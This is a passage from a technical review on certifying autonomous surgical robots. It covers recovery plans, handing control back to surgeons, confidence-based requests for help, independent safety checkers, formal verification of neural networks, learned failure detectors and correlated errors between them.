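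The *RoboRecover* (2026) benchmark suggests how to run the tests. It starts a robot in the middle of a task that has already gone off course and measures whether the robot can still finish. States that defeated one learned controller were often recoverable by another, so a failure reflects the controller as well as the difficulty of the state. A surgical version could set up the instruments and a perfused organ (one with liquid pumped through its vessels) to reproduce each complication on the list. *Towards Agentic Robots* points out that testers can examine detection and the choice of repair separately. They should do so, and then run the whole cycle under a time limit.

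The longest adjustment time is the one that matters, and testing alone can't establish it. Ginesi's planner took about 16 times as long in its hardest case as in its easiest, and a more complicated scene could take even longer. A time limit is a dependable solution. If the planner has not finished after 2 seconds, the robot stops searching and uses a default behaviour. The certifier then has to verify only that the timer works and that the default is acceptable when the limit is reached.

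The third matter is how far the robot may change a plan before it is effectively a new one. The manufacturer could declare limits such as these, which are illustrative:

| Part of the plan | Permitted change |
|---|---|
| Position of the artery | Up to 15 mm from where the robot last saw it clearly |
| Direction of approach | Up to 20 degrees |
| Size of the stored movement | 0.8 to 1.25 times the original |
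| Order of the steps | None; the forceps pinch before the clip closes |
| Maximum pull on the artery | None |

The size limit would have prevented the doubled arch over the duct. If a plan needs a larger change, it counts as unavailable and the surgeon has to deal with the problem. The six adjustable quantities are three position coordinates, two direction angles and the size. Testing every combination of their lowest, middle and highest values takes 3⁶ = 729 simulated runs, or about 12 hours at a minute each. Tight limits make this testing more convincing but leave more patients without a usable plan.

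### Self-correction as a recovery plan

Fiazza and Fiorini ask for recovery plans calculated beforehand. Taken literally, this excludes SRT-H, which has no precomputed plans that anyone could review. It does have a set of 18 corrective instructions, but an instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me" does not specify how far or how fast the gripper moves. The lower network determines that during the operation.

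The same literal reading would also be a problem for the logic-based planner, because nobody had listed the plan of parking a ring on the grey peg. That planner is acceptable because every plan it can produce obeys rules that people wrote and can check. A certifier could therefore ask for recoveries that stay within set bounds, instead of a list of every recovery. A learned robot could partly meet that requirement if a separate program enforced limits on its position, force and time.

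The timing of a correction also matters. Re-aiming the applier before a clip closes is ordinary skill, and surgeons do it constantly without calling it a recovery plan. It seems reasonable to let a learned robot do the same within such limits, and to judge it by how often it completes the step safely. The case for a stored plan is much stronger after a cut or a tear, when a wrong correction may be impossible to undo.

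A manufacturer might still argue that its learned robot handles bleeding better than any stored plan. The manufacturer would then have to promise an outcome instead of a sequence of actions, namely that from any starting state in a defined range, the robot will stop the bleeding within 20 seconds, without exceeding the force limit, in a stated share of cases. Testing this would take many more than eight trials, and they would have to include bleeding. SRT-H's nearly 50 successful corrections provide little evidence here, since none began with an injured vessel.

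## Handing control back to the surgical team

When a robot has no suitable default behaviour or recovery plan left, it has to hand the operation back to the surgical team. Nearly every design uses this as the last resort, because a surgeon can finish by keyhole or open surgery without the robot, and because the designer doesn't have to foresee what went wrong. Handover is easier with today's robots, because the surgeon is usually already holding the controls, than at autonomy level 3 or 4, where the surgeon may have only watched for the past hour.

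A handover needs an alarm that people notice, a surgeon who understands the situation, and either working controls or a way for the team to reach the patient directly. It must be complete before the patient comes to harm. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* notes that either the robot or the surgeon may start a handover, and that researchers rarely assess how well surgical robots manage it.

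### Taking the controls

The clearest definitions of handover timing come from research on self-driving cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. The time budget is how long the driver has before the automation switches off. A short takeover time does not show that the driver understood the situation, because the first input may be wrong.

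No one seems to have published a takeover time for a surgeon resuming a task from an autonomous robot. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest substitute, an experiment in which 15 licensed drivers used a da Vinci console as a driving simulator. While the car drove itself, the drivers kept their heads out of the console and typed a text message. An alarm sounded three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, who in half the runs was safely on the pavement. The drivers took over after an average of 2.7 seconds in runs without a collision and 2.8 seconds in runs with one. A surgeon who was already looking at the screen might react sooner, but would also have to work out what the instruments were holding.

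According to Agler, one of the FDA's concerns about autonomy is that the machine may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it. In the rabbit operations by Yee and colleagues, the surgeon could take back control at any moment, but the network applied the cutting current for only 3.0 to 4.6 seconds per animal. If a surgeon had noticed a wrong cut as it began and needed 2.7 seconds to react, the cut would have been more than half finished by the time it was stopped.

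### Undocking the robot and opening the patient

If the console doesn't work, or the patient needs something the robot can't provide, the team has to undock the robot by taking out the instruments, detaching the arms from the trocars (the tubes through which the instruments enter the body) and moving the machine away. To convert to open surgery, the surgeon also has to leave the console, put on a sterile gown and make a large incision.

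Most of the measured times come from simulations in which a surgeon was steering the robot. Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, staged a cardiac arrest in a manikin 18 times, half with a da Vinci and half with Medtronic's Hugo. In *Emergent robotic surgery conversions*, six teams operated on a pig's heart and lungs with simulated circulation, and the surgeon deliberately cut the artery to the lung.

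| Stage | Average time | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Undocking a da Vinci | 21 s | Simulated cardiac arrest |
| Undocking a Hugo | 41 s | Simulated cardiac arrest |
| Undocking without an emergency | 4.0 min (da Vinci), 5.6 min (Hugo) | Real patients |
| Surgeon reaches the patient after deciding to convert | 132 s (range 90 to 193) | Simulated bleeding |
| Removing all instruments | 216 s (range 89 to 266) | Simulated bleeding |
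| Undocking and stowing all arms | 71 s (range 31 to 214) | Simulated bleeding |

The figures for real patients come from an earlier study by the group that ran the arrest simulations, with the same staff. Urgency explains part of the large difference, but the use of a manikin may also explain some of it, because pulling an instrument out too fast cannot injure a manikin.

Suppose a team removing a gallbladder took as long over the three stages of conversion as the six teams in the lung simulation, and the artery was losing 1 ml of blood a second, as in the earlier example of the slipped clip. The loss would reach half a litre after 500 seconds. Completed one after another, the three stages would take between 355 and 490 seconds, so the slowest team would have 10 seconds to open the abdomen and find the artery before the loss reached half a litre. The stages can overlap, since staff can remove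 instruments while the surgeon puts on a gown, but even with complete overlap they would take 214 to 266 seconds, far longer than the 20 seconds for which the open end of the artery stays visible.

What the robot does during the handover matters more than saving a few seconds in undocking. The patient can wait several minutes if the robot's forceps keep the artery pinched, but the bleeding resumes if the robot lets go so that staff can remove the arm. Surgical teams already treat keeping hold as a rule for surgeon-controlled robots. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked a panel of 52 people who work with surgical robots to vote on proposed instructions over several rounds. In the final round, all 40 voters agreed that the arm controlling a bleed should stay in place until the team has another way to control the bleeding.

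The panel also wanted the surgeon to announce which arm must stay in place, and the team to repeat it aloud. With an autonomous robot, the surgeon may not know which arm that is. If the robot itself put the forceps on the artery, its alarm has to identify the arm holding them, and its software has to keep that arm still while the team detaches the others.

Some delays come from simple mistakes. In *Simulated life-threatening emergency during robot-assisted surgery*, staff pulled the trocars out of the patient but left them attached to the robot, which then could not be moved away. The team took 417 seconds on average to restore stable circulation, and 224 seconds when they repeated the exercise seven weeks later. In six of the nine runs by Hübler and colleagues, contact with Hugo's arms during undocking set off warning sounds when people needed to hear each other.

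*Emergent robotic surgery conversions* cites a US database in which about one in 93 robotic operations to remove part of a lung ended in an emergency conversion to open surgery. Surgeons converted 6% of the operations, and 17.9% of those conversions were emergencies.

### How well people supervise

In the driving experiment, collisions were more closely related to drivers' awareness of the situation than to how quickly they took over. After each run, Levendovics and colleagues asked the drivers what they had noticed, such as the cause of the alarm and the direction of the road, and scored their situational awareness. The score averaged 3.9 in runs without a collision and 2.8 in runs with one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.078). In the third and fourth runs, lower awareness was associated with more collisions (correlations of about −0.6 in each). Takeover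 time had no significant relationship with collisions. The experiment had 15 drivers, all of whom had been told to look away, so it can only suggest what might happen to a badly distracted surgeon.

Surgeons can lose awareness of their surroundings even while they are operating. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that the console shuts out the room, so the surgeon cannot clearly see the patient, the robot's arms or the team, and that assistants at the bedside may disengage when the robot leaves them less to do. An autonomous robot could worsen both problems, since it gives the surgeon less to do as well.

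Experience does not necessarily make people intervene sooner. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared novice, intermediate and experienced supervisors of a robot that navigated mapped spaces. Expertise had a moderate effect on when they stepped in (partial η² = 0.10, or roughly a tenth of the variation not explained by other factors), and the type of failure had a larger one (0.31). Novices relied on obvious cues, such as a robot stuck near a wall, while people who knew the robot were willing to give it more time to solve the problem itself. Waiting is sensible when a robot is stuck in a corridor, but it would be dangerous if a surgical robot were about to cut the wrong duct.

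Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement even when the machine is wrong. Agler calls it well documented across healthcare AI but gives no effect size, and no trial seems to have measured it in surgeons supervising an autonomous robot. Fiazza and Fiorini claim that people cannot stay attentive through hours of passive watching, but they cite no experiment. The claim is plausible, and a certifier should probably assume it is true, but nobody can yet say how many errors a supervising surgeon would miss after two uneventful hours.

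They make an exception for people who are actively interacting with what they monitor, and one animal experiment fits that exception. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot moved the camera while surgeons removed a kidney from live animals. For an expert, 90.8% of the automation ran without intervention, compared with 76.6% for a non-expert. These surgeons had good reason to notice a bad view because they were operating through it. There was only one operation at each level of experience, so little can be concluded from the difference between them.

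### Robots that ask for help

In confidence-based handover, the robot estimates how reliable its next action will be and signals for a human to take over when the estimate is too low. Axel Krieger, who led the work on STAR, described it to Maryland Today as giving control to whichever of the robot and the human can better perform the next step, with the human always in ultimate control.

Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested the idea on a research version of the da Vinci. The robot had to pull a piece of chicken or beef into a target shape. Five neural networks, trained on the same simulated examples from different random starting weights, each proposed a movement pᵢ, and the robot carried out the average p̄. The disagreement between the networks is

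V = (1/5) Σ ‖pᵢ − p̄‖²

The obvious rule would be to ask for help when V is large, but V turned out to be a poor predictor of failure. The change in V after the first movement was much better. In trials that went on to succeed, the disagreement usually dropped sharply, so the robot asked for help if

V₁ − V₀ > −0.310

that is, if V had not fallen by at least 0.310. The team chose this limit from 30 earlier trials and then ran 40 new ones:

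| | Robot asked for help | Robot carried on |
|---|---|---|
| It would have failed alone | 19 | 2 |
| It would have succeeded alone | 4 | 15 |

When the robot asked for help, a person finished the task by remote control. This reduced failures from 21 of the 40 trials to two, and the limit chosen on chicken also worked on beef. Both remaining failures were among the 17 trials in which the robot did not ask for help, so the lack of a request did not guarantee success. A second limit, on the rotation of the instrument, reduced the missed failures to one but raised the false alarms from four to nine. In a separate task with two arms, the robot asked for help in seven of ten trials, although only one of the ten needed it.

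"Failure" here meant the meat had the wrong shape. The meat wasn't bleeding while the person took over, so the experiment tested whether the robot requested help in the right cases, but not whether help came in time. Comparing the networks also misses any mistake they all make, as happened with the same kind of check in *RESETTLE*. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) uses a similar group of networks to return control to the surgeon and suggests training the robot further on the surgeon's corrections.

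*General-purpose foundation models for increased autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (Schmidgall, Kim et al., 2024) proposes conformal prediction, which turns a network's confidence into a statistical guarantee. Engineers take n examples that the network has not trained on and score how badly its output fits the right answer for each. They sort the scores from low to high and use the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as a cut-off. With 99 examples and α = 0.05, that is the 95th score. During the operation, the robot keeps every possible answer that scores no worse than the cut-off. With α = 0.05, this set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time. The robot continues if the set contains only "cystic duct", but asks the surgical team if it also contains "main bile duct".

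The guarantee holds on average over patients who resemble the examples. A patient with unusual duct anatomy may be one of the 5%, or may not resemble the examples at all, and such patients need the guarantee most. Schmidgall's group had not tested the method in surgery.

### Whether a surgeon must stay in the loop

Fiazza and Fiorini see the surgeon as temporary support. They think a robot can often notice that something may be going wrong before it can work out what the problem is. They want the robot to monitor itself and prompt the surgeon at specific moments, with the information needed to check the problem by eye. The surgeon then adds a different kind of judgement instead of duplicating the robot's.

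In *The Bot is Up!*, Jones and Bramstedt (2026) argue on precautionary grounds that a surgeon must stay in the loop for now, able to override the robot at all times and accountable for the operation. In one of their fictional cases, no surgeon is watching when a robot misses a tumour beside the tissue it is removing. Patients seem to share their view. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot operated.

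Jones and Bramstedt also want robots to admit when they don't know what to do, so the two sides are fairly close. They disagree about what a surgeon contributes between prompts. The experiment by Thompson and colleagues supports prompting, which caught 19 of 21 failures without relying on anyone to spot them. The two missed failures are a reason to keep somebody watching. But a surgeon who has come to trust the robot might miss the tumour too, which weakens that example as an argument for keeping a surgeon in the loop.

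During conversions, surgeons who were already in the operating room needed 90 to 193 seconds to reach the patient's side, and one in another building would need longer. A robot that can cause bleeding should therefore have a surgeon close by, whether or not that surgeon is watching the operation. The delay also counts against having one surgeon supervise several operations at once, a hope that Schmidgall and colleagues mention, unless each patient has someone else ready to open the abdomen. Until somebody measures surgeons' continuous attention, a manufacturer should get little credit in its risk calculations for a surgeon who is merely watching.

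### What a certifier could check

An alarm during clipping might read: "Stopped. Camera lost. Clip half closed on cystic duct. Left forceps holding artery shut: do not remove." It gives the reason for the stop, the state of the tissue and the one action that would make things worse. A certifier could test the alarm by stopping a simulation and questioning surgeons who had not been watching. They would see the alarm for five seconds before the screen went blank, then say what each instrument was holding and what they would do next. The audit log should record the alarm as the surgeon received it.

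Teams need to drill on the model of robot being certified, because 12 of the 37 instructions that Ryan and colleagues' panel agreed on depend on how the robot is built. Only 28 of the panel's 52 members worked in units with a formal protocol for emergency undocking. Practice helps. Hübler's teams started chest compressions 58 seconds after the arrest in their first run and 32 seconds after it in an unannounced run three to five months later. The slowest run took 106 seconds, which is within the recommended limit of two minutes. In *Design and Implementation of an Emergency Undocking Curriculum for Robotic Surgery*, checklist errors fell from 38 to 17 between simulations, and estimated blood loss fell by 500 ml. A certifier should look at the slowest team as well as the average, and should include runs in which the robot fails to release an instrument.

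The supervising surgeon is the hardest part to test. A realistic trial would have surgeons supervise long, uneventful simulated operations with a few faults planted late, some announced by an alarm and some not. The robot should also raise false alarms at the rate expected in use, since frequent false alarms may teach people to ignore real ones. The trial should measure the time to the surgeon's first correct action, not the first touch of the controls. To show with 95% confidence that surgeons miss fewer than 5% of the planted faults, a manufacturer would need 59 independent trials without a miss. If surgeons miss unannounced faults, such as a wrongly labelled duct, the manufacturer cannot count their supervision as a reliable check on the robot's conclusions.

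## Independent checks on what learned software concludes

If a robot mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct, it may not raise a fault signal, and a watching surgeon may not notice the error. The third item on Fiazza and Fiorini's list, a check based on models and recorded knowledge, is meant to catch such errors. The check has to be independent, which means it does not share the data, software or assumptions that produced the robot's conclusion.

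### A proposer and a checker

In the usual design, a learned component (the proposer) suggests an action, and a simpler one (the checker) decides whether it goes ahead. The checker may be just a page of equations or rules that a certifier can read. The supervising program that calls in a backup controller is one example. A checker can accept the proposed action, limit it (for example, by slowing an approach) or reject it. If the checker rejects the action, the robot uses a default behaviour or asks the surgeon.

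The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 used a similar arrangement. Two programs ran on different microprocessors, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), explain that detecting the disagreement was enough because the crew could land safely without the system. A surgical robot can likewise wait safely just before a cut, with its scissors open, but when an artery is bleeding, refusing to act also harms the patient.

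### Predicting the effect of a command

One way to check a command is to calculate what it would do. For a robot arm, the calculation starts from

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ

where q stands for the joint angles, a dot means the rate of change, M describes the arm's inertia, C the effects of its current motion, g the pull of gravity and τ the turning forces of the motors. The computer inserts the proposed τ, solves for the acceleration q̈ and works out where the instrument would be a moment later. Suppose a command would accelerate the tip at 50 metres per second squared for 10 milliseconds. Starting from rest, the tip would jump 2.5 mm. If the limit is 1 mm per control step, the checker rejects the command before the motors receive it.

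Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues built a detector like this for RAVEN II, the open research robot (*Targeted attacks on teleoperated surgical robots*, 2016). It computes the robot's dynamics in real time to estimate what a command would do, so it can stop a harmful one before the arm responds. Its average accuracy was 90%. Accuracy counts both correct alarms and correct decisions not to raise one, so we can't tell from it how many unsafe commands got through. If one command in 1,000 were unsafe, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

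This check is highly independent of a neural network because it uses the masses and lengths of metal parts and no images. For the same reason, it cannot detect a wrong choice of duct, since a smooth, gentle movement towards the main bile duct also satisfies the equation.

### Keeping instruments out of forbidden regions

A geometric check adds knowledge of where the instrument must not go. The most widely used mathematical tool for this is the control barrier function, a function h(x) of the instrument's position x that is positive in the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The checker allows a velocity u only if

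∇h(x) · u ≥ −γh(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes when the instrument moves at u, and γ is a positive constant. The closer the instrument is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. At the edge, it may only move along it or away from it.

Let h be the distance in millimetres from the scissors to a forbidden zone around the main bile duct, and let γ be 2 per second. The scissors may approach the zone at a speed of up to γh, which is 20 mm per second at 10 mm, 6 mm per second at 3 mm, and zero at the edge. If they start at a distance h₀ outside the zone, their distance after t seconds is at least h₀e^(−2t), which never reaches zero.

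When a proposed velocity breaks the inequality, the checker looks for the nearest velocity that satisfies it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) says the filter changes the command "as little as necessary". For example, if the scissors are 3 mm from the zone and the network proposes moving towards it at 15 mm per second and sideways at 5 mm per second, the checker reduces the approach speed to 6 mm per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

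If breathing moves the tissue towards the scissors at 10 mm per second, and the gap between them may shrink by at most 6 mm per second when they are 3 mm apart, the scissors have to retreat at 4 mm per second or faster. With several forbidden zones, the checker solves all the inequalities together, which avoids the flaw that Kouskoulas and colleagues found in correcting for one virtual wall after another. But if moving tissue closes in from two sides, there may be no velocity that satisfies every inequality, so the designers need a default behaviour for that case.

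Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*, applied barrier functions to cutting early tumours out of the gut lining. The surgeon wants each tumour in one piece so that a pathologist can examine it properly, and the team therefore gave each tumour a zone that the cutting tip may not enter. In a simulation with two tumours close together, the robot cut one out undamaged without touching the other. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* uses a barrier function as a backup. Its main safeguard detects situations unlike the training examples. If that fails, the barrier keeps the instrument inside an egg-shaped region, so that it cannot pull the needle hard enough to tear the tissue.

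A barrier protects whatever region someone has drawn. A mark made by the surgeon, or by a program that locates the main bile duct from an earlier scan, is a separate source of information. If the network that chose which duct to cut also draws the zones, and it confuses the two ducts, the barrier would keep the scissors away from the cystic duct and let them reach the main bile duct.

### Rules from anatomy and surgical knowledge

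To catch that mistake, the checker needs information about bile ducts, which engineers can write as explicit rules. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory robot whose software contains rules such as "containers must be open before pouring". The software also simulates each action and compares the predicted result with what the sensors then detect. Each checking unit returns a yes-or-no decision, a level of confidence, an explanation and possibly a recovery plan. This is a good format for surgery too, because a surgeon can do more with an explanation than with a refusal alone.

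For the gallbladder, surgeons and engineers might write rules like these:

| Rule | If the robot has the cystic duct | If it has the main bile duct |
|---|---|---|
| The tube is no wider than 6 mm | Usually passes | Often passes as well |
| Only two structures still connect to the lower gallbladder, and the tube is one of them | Passes | Fails, if the area is properly cleared |
| The tube has no fork between the planned clip and the gallbladder | Passes | Fails |

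The width rule is weak, since many healthy main bile ducts are no wider than 6 mm. The fork rule is much stronger. The cystic duct joins the main bile duct from the side, so anyone who starts on the main bile duct and follows it towards the gallbladder has to pass the junction, while someone who starts on the cystic duct normally doesn't.

A network might outline a tube, label it "cystic duct" with 97% confidence and propose three clips. The checker then follows the outline towards the gallbladder and looks for a fork. Because the checker applies its own rule to the network's outline, it may fail in the same situation that misled the network. When an assistant pulls hard on the gallbladder, the cystic duct and the main bile duct can line up and look like one continuous tube, with the junction buried in fat. The network outlines one tube, the checker finds no fork, and the robot places the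 clips.

It would help to check the planned clip position with a different measurement. Surgeons can inject a dye that the liver passes into the bile, which makes the ducts glow under near-infrared light. A short program can then trace the glowing tube from the planned clip position to the gallbladder without using the network's labels. If the tube forks, the program rejects the proposal and gives a reason: "Tube branches 8 mm above planned clip; probably main bile duct." The light passes through only a few millimetres of tissue, so fat covering part of the tube can hide a fork. The program should accept the proposal only if it can trace the whole stretch without finding a fork. If it can't trace the whole stretch and has found no fork, it should report "cannot tell".

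The check is still not fully independent, because a smeared lens would spoil both pictures. The rules will also stop the robot in patients with unusual anatomy, such as an extra duct. That seems right, because the experiments with the SRT-H gallbladder robot excluded abnormal organs.

### Verifying a neural network before use

Engineers can also use formal verification to try to prove that the neural network proposing actions will never output a forbidden one for any input in a stated range. Testing every input is impossible, so the verification program calculates with ranges of values instead of individual ones.

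Take a toy network that steers an endoscope up or down. Its inputs are the brightness of the lower half of the picture, a, and of the upper half, b. A very bright area means that the wall of the gut is close. The network computes two scores,

up = 2a − b and down = b − a

and picks the higher. The requirement is that it never steers up when the wall is just above, say for a between 0 and 0.6 and b between 0.8 and 1.

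Over that whole range, "up" lies between −1.0 and 0.4, and "down" between 0.2 and 1.0. These ranges overlap, so they don't yet show whether the network always follows the rule. The program then splits the inputs in two. When a is at most 0.3, "up" is at most −0.2 and "down" is at least 0.5, which proves that this half is safe. In the other half, the program finds a violation at a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, where "up" scores 0.4 and "down" scores 0.2, so the endoscope would steer into the wall. Further splitting shows that the network breaks the rule in about 2.8% of the range. In a real network, the ranges become wider and less informative as the program carries them through many layers.

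Two early studies from Verona, both co-authored by Fiorini, applied this to simulated surgery. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to lift fat off a kidney and expose a tumour. They trained one version with a safety penalty, which reduced its reward whenever it touched an organ or left a safe workspace, and another without the penalty. They then checked both against 11 rules about the limits of the workspace. On average, the version trained with the penalty violated a rule in 3.07% of the input range, compared with 27.02% for the other. Both exposed the tumour about equally well.

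Nine of the 11 rules had no violations after safety training, but the rule for keeping the arm away from the spine failed in 24.4% of the input range, a serious weakness that the average does not show. An operation does not visit all inputs equally often, so the percentage is not generally an upper limit on the probability of a violation, although Pore and colleagues describe it as one. A robot that spent half its time in the unsafe 3% of inputs would be unsafe half the time. In 1,000 simulated runs, the robot seldom entered the unsafe region, which is reassuring as long as real operations resemble the simulation.

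The team also trained a network on only three of the safety rules, and it satisfied all three perfectly. However, its violation rate on one of the omitted rules was 100%, compared with 29.8% for the network that had no safety training. Training on the three rules may have made violations of the omitted rule more likely.

Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, used verification to choose among networks trained to steer a simulated endoscope through the colon. They trained thousands and checked 300 from each of two training methods against four rules like the one in the toy example. Three of the 300 trained with a limit on wall contact passed, and none of those trained without the limit did. Both methods produced networks that steered the endoscope to the end of every test colon, so testing only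 for that would not have separated the safe networks from the rest. In one unsafe network, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 turned a safe movement into a dangerous one.

Both networks had very small inputs. Corsi and colleagues reduced each endoscope picture to 16 brightness values, partly because verifying a network that takes full images requires so much computation. Splitting the range of each of the 16 values in two gives 65,536 boxes to check. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image-recognition networks, has 150,528 values. Verification programs avoid most of the splitting, but the computation still grows very quickly with the number of values.

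The main obstacle to verifying the gallbladder robot is that nobody can write down the set of all pictures that show a main bile duct, as engineers can state "the upper squares are bright" as a range of numbers. Manganaris and colleagues make a precise specification the starting point for any formal method, and a faster computer would not supply one. Verification is therefore more useful for the parts of the robot that work with positions, distances and forces than for the part that recognises anatomy.

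### A learned failure detector

A runtime monitor watches the robot during the operation and raises an alarm when the robot departs from what is allowed or expected. If people can't write down what a mistake looks like, the monitor might learn it from examples. The strongest results for a learned monitor in surgical tasks come from *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Huang, Cai and colleagues submitted the paper in July 2026, and a journal accepted it in November.

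Their detector learns only from successful demonstrations, so nobody has to collect examples of failure, which are scarce in surgery. It learns to predict which pictures could plausibly follow, given four recent pictures and the next four commanded movements. During a run, it scores how far the actual picture is from these predictions. The team set the alarm threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs.

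The team tested the detector on two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and on two tasks with a research version of the da Vinci, pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a small tube. Using a camera on the instrument's wrist, the detector caught 306 of 320 failed runs (95.6%) and raised false alarms in two of 80 successful ones (2.5%). When the team trained it four times from different starting points, it caught an average of 93.4% of failures and raised false alarms in an average of 4.7% of successful runs. With a fixed camera overlooking the scene, the original detector caught only 46.2% of failures.

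It did better on failures the team caused deliberately, such as blurring the picture or making the gripper open, than on those that arose naturally (98.7% against 87.8%). It was weakest on position errors, such as missing the post, and caught 82% of them. In surgery, putting a clip on the wrong duct would be closer to this kind of error than to a blurred picture.

On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. That may be soon enough to recover a dropped needle, but scissors can close in less than a second, so a monitor that detects failures from an action's visible result can't replace a check made before the cut.

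The detector is also only partly independent of the robot it monitors. Both use the same pretrained network to turn images into numbers. If that network gives nearly the same numbers for the two ducts, neither the robot nor the detector can tell them apart. Both also learned from the same demonstrations, performed by one operator for each task. If that operator never encountered a duct crossing an artery, neither system was trained on that case.

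Even a completely separate copy of the detector would have trouble noticing that a robot had clipped the wrong duct, because it compares what happened with what the commands should have produced. When a robot neatly clips the main bile duct, each picture follows from the last as expected. On a literal reading, a detector like this one does not satisfy Fiazza and Fiorini's third item, since they ask for checks based on models and recorded knowledge. It is still worth having to detect dropped needles, slipping tissue and frozen cameras.

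The same experiments suggest that making a monitor more independent can greatly reduce its performance. Huang and colleagues also tried a general-purpose vision-language model, which had learned from other data and received a written description of each task and its possible failures. It caught about 20% of failures at best and raised false alarms in at least 12.5% of successful runs. The model was small and had no surgical training, and larger ones may do much better. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) pairs a monitor that detects erratic behaviour in household-style robots with a vision-language model that detects a lack of progress. A surgical robot could clip the wrong duct without behaving erratically or stalling, so a surgical version would need a third monitor to check anatomy.

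### Why shared mistakes matter

Suppose the robot's network labels the duct wrongly in 1% of cases, and the checker also gives the wrong verdict in 1% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong together in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of cases. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the joint probability is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

with p = 0.01. Even a weak correlation matters a great deal:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | In 100,000 decisions |
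|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 505 |
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |

If the checker's errors have a correlation of 0.1 with the network's, the checker misses about 11% of the network's errors, although it is wrong in only 1% of all cases. A certifier who knew only the checker's overall accuracy would underestimate the share of network errors it misses by a factor of about eleven.

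Failures are usually correlated because some cases are hard for everybody. For example, fat over the junction makes the duct difficult to identify. The classic evidence comes from ordinary programs. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem, without discussing it with each other. Each program then faced one million random tests, and all of them passed more than 99%. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two tests eight programs failed together.

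Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Both mistakes arose because the students found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because of the specification.

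Some supporters of using several program versions criticised the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that it had tested only whether the versions fail independently, not whether having several is useful. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested both when they repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They had the agents write the same program and kept 48 versions that passed an entry test. Two or more versions failed together 429 times in a million tests, against 115 expected if they failed independently. The team then combined the programs in every possible group of three and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a group.

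Grouping the programs reduced failures by two-thirds, which is valuable. But if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged fewer than one failure per million. The usual calculation, which assumes independence, overstated the benefit by a factor of hundreds.

The surgical failure detector shows a similar pattern on a small scale. It missed 14 of the 320 failures. Huang and colleagues combined it with a second detector, which judges whether a single picture looks unusual and missed 122 on its own. Nine failures escaped both detectors, compared with about five expected if their misses were unrelated. The numbers are too small to prove much, but both detectors had trouble with the ring that missed its post, and both had learned from the same demonstrations.

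Engineers can't simply assume that the learned software and its check err independently and test that assumption later. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption when the required reliability is extremely high. Even for a modest limit of 0.01%, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 independent trials without a joint error to show with 95% confidence that such errors are no more frequent than that.

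A more practical test is to collect, say, 200 cases in which the network labelled a duct wrongly and count how many the checker catches. This measures the share of errors caught directly, without assuming anything about the correlation between the checker's errors and the network's. The manufacturer should collect cases from several hospitals and include inflamed and unusual anatomy, since a checker may catch errors in easy cases but miss them in difficult ones. The share caught would also be a sensible basis for the threshold of independence that Fiazza and Fiorini left open.

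### When most alarms are false

A good detector of rare events still raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is a failure, the detector catches 95% of failures, and it raises an alarm for 2% of good decisions. In 100,000 decisions:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good decisions | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

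Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 4.5%. A perfect detection rate would raise that only to 4.8%, or 100 of 2,098. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would make almost half the alarms real.

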